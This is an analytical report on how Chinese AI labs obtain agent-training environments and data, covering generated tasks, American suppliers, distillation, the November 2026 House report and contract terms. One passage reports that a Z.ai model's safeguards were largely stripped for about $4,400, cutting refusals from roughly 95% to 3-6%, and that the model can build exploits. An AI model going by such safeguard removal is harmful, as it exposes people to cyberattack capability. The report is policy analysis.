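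The general tasks are the closest to what American data companies sell. To make one, an AI agent starts with a category such as planning a trip. It gathers information from the web into a database and writes small programs to look things up in it. It then writes an easy task, a solution and a program that checks the solution. If the check fails, the agent corrects the solution or the checking program. Once the solution passes, the agent makes the task harder. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments with an average of 2.4 tasks each.

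One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The budget for the second day's meals and sightseeing depends on the price of that night's hotel. A short program can check a proposed trip, but finding one means searching a huge number of combinations, so a model can write tasks that it usually fails to solve.

Z.ai built its coding environments in much the same way. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 of them, based on real software problems from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. Z.ai also had models write thousands of tasks done by typing commands. For some of these, an agent turned a web page about programming into a task, ran an automatic check on it, and revised the task until it passed.

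But Z.ai also used outside suppliers. It developed mathematics and science questions with "external annotation vendors", who also helped write questions that a model has to answer with tools. It used expert-written responses as examples of good style. Z.ai does not name the vendors, which may have been Chinese, or give the number of questions. It reported improvement in every subject, but it had mixed the vendors' work with public datasets, so the vendors' share of the improvement is unknown.

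Moonshot also trained Kimi K2, its July 2025 model, on a mixture of human-made and model-generated data. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools from GitHub, used models to create over 20,000 more, and generated tens of thousands of examples of models using them. It took coding tasks from GitHub and used expert annotation for some of the mathematics and science questions.

The figures for Kimi K3, a year later, are much larger but measure something else. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, relays that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are disposable computers in which a model can work safely, during training and testing. This figure shows how much K3 practised. Since a model attempts each task many times, there could be far fewer different tasks than sandboxes. Moonshot also trained nine specialised models "in-house" and combined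 their skills in K3, but the tasks those models trained on could still have come from outside the company.

Alibaba went furthest in replacing people, at least for one product. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), it automatically generated the data for every stage of training a model that does long research projects on the web, "without relying on costly human annotation". Yet Alibaba also appears to have bought Mercor's coding environments. A lab can generate most of its tasks and still buy the ones it finds hard to make, and it doesn't have to disclose the purchase.

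*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) concludes from the reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two other Chinese models that synthetic data is central to how the labs train agents. It adds that the labs neither release this data nor describe in detail how they made it.

### DeepSeek's experiment with generated tasks

To test whether its generated tasks were useful, DeepSeek first gave 50 of the general tasks to several models. The DeepSeek model that had written them solved 12% on the first attempt, while GPT-5, the best American model in the test, solved 62%. With four attempts at each task, the figures rose to 26% and 82%.

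The tasks seem to vary a lot in difficulty. If the DeepSeek model had a 12% chance of solving each task, it would have solved about 40% of them within four attempts (1 − 0.88⁴). It actually solved 26%, which suggests that it solves some tasks fairly often and others almost never. Some tasks, though far from all, would therefore provide no useful signal in a group of eight attempts.

The researchers then took a version of V3.2 that had received only supervised fine-tuning and trained it with RL on the general tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use (Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe). An earlier model whose RL had covered only coding and search did no better on these tests than the version without RL, so practice in coding and search apparently did not carry over to other kinds of tools.

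The DeepSeek experiment supports the idea that new environments can improve a Chinese model, and it shows that a lab can produce useful environments without experts. At the usual American prices, 4,417 tasks would cost between about $0.9 million and $9 million. But DeepSeek did not test purchased tasks in the experiment, and tasks made by professionals might have improved the model more or taught it different skills.

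### What models find hard to generate

Trip planning suits this method because a program can check the answer. Most office tasks are harder to generate, partly because they need realistic files. *Agent-R$^2$* (2026) points out that files written by language models lack the layouts, gaps and cross-references of real documents. For example, invented accounts may add up neatly, while an accountant often has to find out why real ones don't. *Agent-R$^2$* therefore starts with real workflows and files and has a model write the instructions and scoring guides around them. This produced about 4,000 tasks.

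Industrial work has a similar problem. Data for training agents in science and industry "remains scarce", according to *Micius-Flash* (2026), whose developers wanted a model for the semiconductor industry. They used expert-reviewed work scenarios to build environments and generate tasks, with models doing most of the repetitive work. The same method produced useful data for game development.

DeepSeek also gets realistic problems from its own staff. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes how employees submit large numbers of cases in which the model failed them, which DeepSeek feeds into its system for generating environments. This should work well for programming and research, which its employees do every day, but less well for reviewing contracts and preparing tax returns, which they presumably do rarely.

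Chinese labs need American suppliers least for coding and web search. They need them more for professional work, where someone has to provide real files or an expert's judgment. Alibaba bought coding environments from Mercor even though coding is the field where Chinese labs are best able to supply themselves. It may have done so to save time or because Mercor's environments were better than its own.

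### The claim about Surge

SemiAnalysis claims that RL environments from Surge played a huge part in Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. The labs' reports neither confirm nor rule this out. Z.ai used outside vendors for GLM-5, a later model, but the ones it mentions worked on mathematics and science questions, and it describes building the coding environments itself. Z.ai may have bought environments for GLM-4.6 and then learned to make its own.

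There is some evidence against the claim about Moonshot. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (3 November 2026) cites an unnamed data supplier who said that Moonshot rarely buys data from outside, that DeepSeek has staff dedicated to buying data, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba bought more in 2026. This is one person's account, and a Chinese supplier might not know about Moonshot's American contracts. Moonshot's habits may also have changed in the ten months or so between the SemiAnalysis article and this account.

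DeepSeek's published test results also allow a rough comparison between its model and Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Test of tool use | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 74.3 | 80.3 |
| MCP-Universe | 35.6 | 45.9 |
| MCP-Mark | 20.4 | 38.0 |
| Tool-Decathlon | 17.6 | 35.2 |

DeepSeek's model, trained on tasks that other models had generated, outscored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on these four tests, so they show no large advantage from Surge's environments. But DeepSeek chose the tests and ran at least two of them on its own systems. The two models also differ in many other ways, and DeepSeek may have bought data too. Kimi K2 Thinking might have scored even lower without Surge's help. The comparison is therefore only a reason to doubt that the advantage was "huge".

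### Distillation as a substitute

*US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026), published on 9 September 2026, reported a warning from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI that AI companies based in China were using distillation against the leading American models. Attackers use distillation to train a different model and to understand how the American model reasons.

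In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends the American model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning in which a model, rather than a human expert, writes the answers. It costs far less than hiring lawyers or accountants, and the developer can choose questions in the fields where its own model is weak.

Labs also use the word "distillation" for something entirely ordinary. DeepSeek trains separate models for mathematics, programming and other fields, then has them write training data for its main model. At the end of post-training, Z.ai has its new model learn from earlier versions that were each better at something. For every word the new model writes, it computes:

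advantage = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

Suppose the student gives a word a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8. The advantage is the natural logarithm of 4, about +1.39, so training makes the word more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the advantage is −1.39. The student gets a signal on each word, whereas a grader would give it one score for the whole attempt. Z.ai can do this because it owns both models and can read their probabilities. A customer of an American lab normally receives only the text, so distilling from Claude or GPT is cruder.

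Z.ai also used American models to find problems for GLM-5. It looked for problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. For this, it only needed to know whether the stronger models succeeded. A problem they can solve is unlikely to be broken, and a data company would otherwise have to pay experts to check this.

Unlike the distillation the agencies described, a lawful purchase requires the agreement of the seller, who can investigate the customer, set terms or refuse. A purchase can also provide a different kind of training. A model that imitates distilled answers will usually remain less capable than the model that produced them, whereas an RL environment rewards any approach that works, so a model trained in one can become better at the task than whoever designed it.

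Distillation therefore replaces purchased demonstrations fairly well and purchased environments less well, although a lab could also ask an American model to write tasks and graders. To show how much China lacks, Dagher cites the view of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Chinese labs harvest American models' outputs because China's data industry is immature. But if labs already distill to make up for missing data, a ban would give them reason to distill more. Distillation may also be harder for the government to detect than a sale recorded in a data company's books, because it may be spread over thousands of customer accounts that look normal.

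### UniPat, Humanlaya and other Chinese suppliers

In September 2026, the Chinese data company UniPat was reportedly in talks to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Huxiu reported that Alibaba was leading the investment, with Tencent and Sequoia China joining. UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, had worked on training and training materials for Alibaba's Qwen models. If the reports are right, two companies that Forbes linked to Mercor are also paying to develop a supplier in China.

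Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* puts one Chinese company's orders at $30 million. Investors valued the company at $1 billion, about 33 times that amount, while Mercor's $10 billion valuation was about five times its annualised revenue in June 2026. The Chinese company's total orders were also smaller than the $50 million that AfterQuery was earning from China alone.

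Some of the products are close to what American companies sell. Humanlaya looks for the records of bankrupt companies that had about 100 employees at their peak. The emails, chats and business files show how a company worked, and Humanlaya can rebuild the company's software around them so that a model can practise using it. This addresses the shortage of realistic documents. UniPat has published 3,213 cases from medicine, finance and law, each with about 22 scoring criteria, and 106 tasks that a model performs in 23 business programs. Copula Lab is working on long financial tasks in Chinese.

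Other suppliers are less advanced. Many still deliver a fixed record of a person completing the task. Such a record can serve as a demonstration but is of little use for RL, because the environment may not respond if a model tries a different step. There are also unconfirmed accounts of experts putting their names on synthetic data and of labs buying questions to raise their test scores.

Faults of this kind also occur in American data. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known American set of hand-checked coding problems. OpenAI stopped using it, and reviewers who examined 138 of its problems found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

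Huxiu puts the Chinese data industry about six months to a year behind the American one. This is a journalist's rough estimate, but it is consistent with a market that has money and some good products but not yet reliable quality.

### Dependence or replacement

One reading is that American supply matters a great deal. Lambert's impression of China's data industry supports this, and Dagher quotes a Z.ai co-founder's complaint in People's Daily that China's high-quality data is "fragmented and scattered". The large Chinese companies can generate tasks themselves and test whether purchased data helps, and they still bought more from outside suppliers this year.

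On this reading, money alone will not quickly produce a Chinese equivalent of Surge. The people Barber and Denain interviewed regarded quality control at scale as the industry's main bottleneck and said that finding experts was easier than managing them. Companies learn quality control by completing many orders, and American companies have completed far more than Chinese ones.

The other reading is that Chinese labs can replace most of what they buy, and a ban would help them do it. DeepSeek and Z.ai have built tens of thousands of tasks from public material, and suppliers such as UniPat are starting to cover professional work. If a ban moved only a tenth of the reported $500 million to the company with $30 million in orders, its orders would rise to $80 million and it would gain the experience it lacks.

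A person with knowledge of DeepSeek told Huxiu that nine-tenths of the lab's researchers work on data and that teams waiting for computing time label data themselves. This could mean that DeepSeek can't buy the data it needs and has to use some of China's best researchers as labellers, or equally that it has built up a skill that makes it independent of suppliers.

The two readings conflict less if they describe different periods. A ban would probably hurt Chinese labs most in its first six months to a year, especially in finance, law and medicine, and less as Chinese suppliers improved. It would affect coding least. Some gaps could last longer if, for instance, a lab wanted its model to practise American law, because a Chinese company would struggle to find the hundreds of American lawyers needed.

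### The gap between Chinese and American models

If American data mattered a great deal, its effect might be visible in the gap between Chinese and American models. In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, but worse than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek thought the gap between open and closed models was widening.

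By the following summer the gap looked smaller. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but it beat all the other models in Moonshot's tests. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, so Moonshot was more than five weeks behind. The size of the gap depends on the test. K3 was four points below Fable 5 on Moonshot's own coding test, but genaiassembling reports that it ranked above every closed model on WebDev Arena, where people compare two models' web pages without knowing which model made which.

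Neither a small gap nor a large one reveals what purchased data contributed, because the gap that remains already includes its effect:

observed gap = gap without the purchased data − time the data saved

An observed gap of three months doesn't show how much time the data saved. The data may have saved none, or the lab could have been seven months behind without it, which would mean the data saved four months.

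American labs also buy data, in much larger quantities. If data from the same suppliers moves both American and Chinese labs ahead by two months, the gap between them stays the same, even though the data has helped the Chinese labs considerably. Other causes of the gap change at the same time. DeepSeek blamed the gap on inefficient handling of long texts, too little computing for post-training, and agents that adapted poorly to new situations. More varied training tasks would mainly help with the last of these. Moonshot reports that K3 uses computing about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but this figure combines the effects of a new design with those of better training methods and data.

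Test scores can also mislead. He Yunzhong, a researcher at Scale AI, said in an interview published in October by TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology site, that a company producing large amounts of data resembling a particular test may mainly be raising scores on that test. If a Chinese lab bought such data, its models would appear to catch up with their rivals without becoming as useful in real work.

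### How to measure the contribution

Measuring how much the purchased data adds would take three training runs that start from the same model and use the same amount of computing. The first would use only tasks the lab made itself. The second would add tasks from an American data company, and the third would instead add the best replacements the lab could get for the same money, whether from Chinese suppliers, distillation or generated tasks. Researchers would then test all three models on work that doesn't resemble any of the added tasks. They would also repeat each run, because training results vary by chance.

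Suppose that the scores came out like this:

| Training tasks | Invented score |
|---|---|
| The lab's own | 40 |
| The lab's own plus American data | 46 |
| The lab's own plus replacements | 44 |

American data adds six points here, but without it the lab would lose only two, because replacements would make up the other four. If the lab's models normally improve by two points a month, a ban would delay the lab by about a month. The effect could be very different for coding and legal work, so each would need its own test.

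Chinese labs that train with and without a supplier's data already have part of this information, but they have no reason to publish it. DeepSeek's experiment with generated tasks resembles the third run but includes nothing like the second. An American data company could run the whole comparison without a Chinese lab's help, because it has the environments and could start from a model that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-V3-Base. A finished model would be a poor starting point because it might already have been trained on purchased data.

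At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, the three runs of 1,000 tasks each would cost about $7 million before any repeats. That is less than 2% of what Chinese labs reportedly spend on American data in a year.

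## The House report and the dispute among data companies, November and December 2026

The sellers' records would show what the Chinese labs bought, and Congress has the power to demand them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a 50-page report titled *Beijing's AI Playbook*. One of its five findings mentions sales of training data. Two weeks later, the data companies were arguing publicly about the sales.

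### The finding on training data

In the third finding, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner claim that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models (distillation). They also claim that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC models" (the PRC is the People's Republic of China), but the finding does not specify how much purchased data contributed to that progress.

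The evidence for the two claims, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), differs in quality. On distillation, the chairmen cite the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, which assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. On data sales, they cite the Forbes figure of about $500 million a year and present it as reported, not confirmed. The figure is a second-hand estimate from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and EconoTimes notes that it covers a broad category of spending. Forbes, the New York Post and the House report all rely on this estimate, so they are not three independent sources for the figure.

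The committees do not appear to have investigated the sellers. The inquiry's scope included the models' data and training, according to the press release that accompanied the report, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). But none of the three companies that supplied documents and briefings is a data company. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding program, all use Chinese models.

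Nothing suggests that the chairmen relied on the October report. They opened their investigation in April, and the two sources cited for the third finding date from August and September. But they also consulted other public research not listed in their foreword, so they may have read the October report in the 25 days between Christensen's coverage of it on Townhall and their own publication.

Most of *Beijing's AI Playbook* is about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open-weight models. The chairmen warned that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

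### Recommendations that would affect data sales

One of the chairmen's 12 recommendations deals directly with the trade. Fenkell wrote on 5 December that the committees had recommended that Congress examine these sales. An inquiry was a more reasonable next step than a ban because the chairmen had an estimate reported by Forbes but no records from the sellers.

Several other recommendations could affect data companies indirectly.

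| Recommendation | Likely effect on data sales to China |
|---|---|
| Congress examines the sales | Could reveal products, customers and prices, but would stop nothing by itself |
| Impose costs on illicit extraction | Would restrict sales if the penalty put a lab on the Entity List |
| Bar Chinese models from federal contract work | Would limit the models a data company uses for federal customers, but not whom else it sells to |
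| Set a standard for identifying a product's underlying model | Little or none |
| Build an American open-weight initiative | Would not restrict sales, but could give data companies another customer at home |

The standard for identifying models would let an American buyer learn that a product contains, say, Qwen, but not which American company's data had helped to train Qwen. Under the open-weight initiative, a new American developer would need demonstrations and environments, and its orders could replace some of the income that a seller lost by leaving China. The initiative would also partly address Sean Cai's worry that export restrictions would leave American open-source developers without affordable data.

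### The annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military

The report has an annex, less than a page long, on Zhipu (Z.ai) and the Cyberspace Force of the People's Liberation Army. The chairmen report that people associated with the force's 1st Bureau visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. According to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Z.ai. They did not say what the visitors discussed.

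The visits are more direct evidence of a military connection than a place on the Pentagon's list, but they don't show what the visitors wanted. They might have been seeking a model adapted for espionage, or been ordinary customers looking at office software. The report's classified annex may contain more evidence.

Z.ai's models seem to be good at the kind of work the bureau does. In September an American developer reported that the newest one could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bot Mutiny relays an estimate that removing most of the model's safeguards cost $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6%. None of this shows that American training data contributed to the model's ability.

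Outside the annex, the chairmen cite military procurement notices that name several commercial models. McFaul and colleagues planned to study such notices after their work on contract awards.

| Date of notice | Models named | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Z.ai's GLM | A military office network |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Development work for a command information system |
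| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax's models | Writing software and building AI agents on an internal network |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training range |

A notice shows what the military wanted to buy, but not whether it bought or used it. IANS reports that the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The notices still considerably strengthen the argument that better Chinese models would serve the military, because they span nearly two years and cover work from medicine to cyber attack. The May notice required the models to run without internet access, which open weights make possible without the lab's help.

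They also suggest the clearest available link between an American seller and the Chinese military. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. In May, the military asked for models that could write software, including Alibaba's Qwen. But nobody has shown that Alibaba trained a Qwen model on Mercor's environments, that the training made a noticeable difference, or that the military then used that version.

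The May notice is also an example of the gap in McCaul's proposed rule. The Chinese military asked for Kimi by name, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is not on the Pentagon's list.

### Mercor's plans and the attacks on it

On 30 November, ten days after the House report, Osawa reported Mercor's plan for an Asian office, citing two people who knew of it. The plan covered the whole region, so Mercor may have wanted an office even without the Chinese market, but it evidently expected to be able to keep selling in China.

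Within days, competitors publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. On 4 December Куликова, summarising a Forbes article for the Russian business site RB.RU, described a quarrel between Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, and Ali Ansari, who runs micro1, another American data company. A founder of Scale also criticised the sales. Foody confirmed that Mercor had Chinese customers, put them at less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

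Foody's confirmation supports the House finding better than the $500 million estimate does, because it comes from a seller. It establishes that Mercor has Chinese customers, though not what they bought.

Foody's denial and ChinaTalk's account of the sales could both be true. Copying a model usually means distillation, which requires the model's answers, and selling coding environments to Alibaba does not copy Claude in this sense. The headline in Куликова instead describes the accusation as selling OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to China. That would be much more serious, because Mercor would have delivered work the American labs had paid for. No public evidence shows that it did.

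The "less than 1%" is lower than the 2% that Forbes gave for the second quarter, but both can be correct. If Chinese sales stayed the same in dollars, Mercor's total revenue must have more than doubled since then, which is possible for a company growing so fast. Otherwise, Chinese sales fell. At June's rate of about $500 million a quarter, 1% of revenue is $5 million, compared with the $6 million to $10 million that Chinese customers probably spent in the second quarter. Foody might also count customers differently, for example by leaving out a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

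Because that share is so small, Mercor could also give up the business without losing much money, at least until the planned office brings in more of it.

### Scale's policy and its interest in the dispute

Scale and micro1 compete with Mercor, and both could gain customers at its expense if American labs or the Pentagon stopped buying from companies that sell to China. Neither is a neutral critic, though their criticism may still be right.

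On 5 December, the day after that account of the quarrel appeared, Scale restated its refusal to sell to Chinese labs. Fenkell wanted other companies to follow, and thought any data supplier that serves the American military should make clear that it serves only the United States, its allies and its partners.

Fenkell's standard goes well beyond McCaul's demand, which concerned companies on the Pentagon's list. It would bar a supplier with military work from selling to ByteDance or Moonshot, neither of which is on the list. Taken literally, it would also bar such a supplier from selling to customers in countries that are not US allies or partners.

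It would suit Scale very well, because Scale has done national security work since 2020 and its systems have run on classified networks for years. Mercor announced a federal contract to its staff only this July. Scale has also lost orders from rival labs since Meta invested in it, so government customers presumably matter more to it than before.

Still, Scale reportedly gave up a ByteDance deal in 2024, and turning down revenue is stronger evidence of conviction than a statement alone. But the deal also casts some doubt on Fenkell's claim that Scale took its position in its "earliest days". A company with a firm rule would not normally have had such a deal to give up, so Scale may have decided case by case until then. Fenkell's statement also does not define a Chinese lab, so it is unclear whether Scale would sell to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, or to a reseller that might pass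 the data on.

The main evidence of micro1's position is its public criticism of a competitor. Ansari would look foolish if micro1 were itself selling to Chinese labs, but the criticism does not commit the company to anything.

### What contracts can forbid

Fenkell also appealed to the American labs, saying they need to know that their work "stays on their side". The labs can write conditions into their contracts with data companies without waiting for Congress.

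Suppose an American lab orders 500 legal tasks from a data company, each with a case file, an instruction and a scoring guide. A Chinese lab then asks the same company for legal data. Whether the company may supply the data depends on its contract with the American lab and on exactly what it sells to the Chinese lab.

| What the company sells the Chinese lab | Term that would forbid it |
|---|---|
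| The same 500 tasks | Exclusivity, or ownership by the American lab |
| The same tasks with new names and dates | A ban on selling adapted versions |
| New tasks by the same lawyers, checked in the same way | Confidentiality, if the method came from the American lab |
| An off-the-shelf environment built earlier | A ban on serving Chinese labs |

Exclusivity therefore does little to stop sales of the standardised products that Forbes described. To stop them, a lab would have to restrict whom the supplier could sell to. The supplier would probably charge more for this, and a court might not enforce a very broad restriction. A clause that named a few Chinese labs would be easier to defend and to check.

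The third row is the hardest to police. A lawyer who has written 50 good tasks for one lab has learned how to write the next 50, and no contract can make the lawyer forget it. A lab can forbid a supplier to reuse the lab's instructions or a list of its model's weaknesses, but it would struggle to prove that the supplier had used them in a new product.

To detect resale, a lab can put an unusual string of characters in each file and later test whether a Chinese model can complete it. This is easier with open-weight models, which the lab can run on its own computers. The test works best for demonstrations, which a model learns to reproduce word for word, and less well for RL environments, where the model learns mainly from its own attempts. A lab can also reserve the right to inspect a supplier's sales records.

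The known terms of current contracts mostly concern exclusivity, though it is unclear how many contracts are exclusive. Some labs also protect themselves by keeping the work on their own systems, as OpenAI does with Feather. A supplier cannot easily resell files it never stores, although its experts still retain what they have learned. None of the large American labs appears to have announced that its suppliers must refuse Chinese customers. Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned from China in September 2025, but that rule governs the use of Claude and does not restrict whom Anthropic's suppliers may serve.

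A second kind of contract, the terms for using AI models, may matter as much. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms have long forbidden customers to use their models' answers to train competing models. Mercor, which spends more on tokens than on its employees, might break these terms if it used Claude or GPT to help write tasks and then sold them to a Chinese lab, even if no American lab had ordered those tasks. Much would depend on how it used the models. Having Claude write the worked solutions would be more likely to break the terms than having it check spelling. Large suppliers may also have negotiated their own terms, since they routinely make data for several competing American labs.

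The American labs spend enough with data companies to insist on conditions. Mercor's revenue is running at $2 billion a year, of which less than $20 million comes from Chinese customers. A single American lab that accounts for 5% of revenue spends $100 million a year, so losing it should hurt Mercor more than losing all its Chinese business.

Meta's departure shows that such a threat has limits. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that Mercor was in talks to double its valuation, months after the March breach led Meta to leave. Mercor had also bought Deeptune, an AI-training startup that Mercor's chief executive had backed. Mercor could evidently survive losing one big lab, though it could hardly ignore several acting together. But labs that agreed to boycott a supplier might face an antitrust complaint, so each would be safer setting its own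 terms.

### Bills and government action by 6 December

Congress had done little about data sales by 6 December. The closest bill was the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April. According to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*, the bill would punish foreign companies that extract abilities from American models through large-scale fraud. It would not stop an American data company from selling to a Chinese lab under an ordinary contract, because that company is neither foreign nor a victim of fraud.

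An expert told O'Brien, in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, that it was hard to judge how far that bill could go and that President Trump might not want to upset Xi Jinping before a visit to Beijing planned for May. The administration later held back from blacklisting DeepSeek for a similar reason. If it was reluctant to punish what its own agencies describe as theft, it is unlikely to restrict lawful sales soon.

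In June, Moylan's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* called for the Commerce Department to report to Congress on China's advanced AI within 180 days and then every year for three years. The reports would have covered China's efforts on AI supply chains, which Commerce could have interpreted to include purchased training data. The reports would not have restricted any sale.

The executive branch could act sooner, since Dagher is probably right that the president could impose at least some restrictions without a new law. But the wider debate in Washington was still about hardware. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing power.

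Congress also had little time to act, because any bill that has not passed when the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027 will lapse. In *Last Chance for Republicans on China*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Scissors (2026) warned on 9 November that passing serious legislation on China before then "won't be easy".

The House could investigate the sales without passing a bill. The chairmen began their investigation of Chinese models in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and published their findings seven months later. They or their successors could send similar letters to Mercor, Surge, Turing and AfterQuery, asking for customer lists, contracts and descriptions of each product delivered to China. Fenkell has offered to share what Scale has learned with members and staff of both parties, but Scale competes with the sellers, and its information would be a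 poor substitute for their own records.
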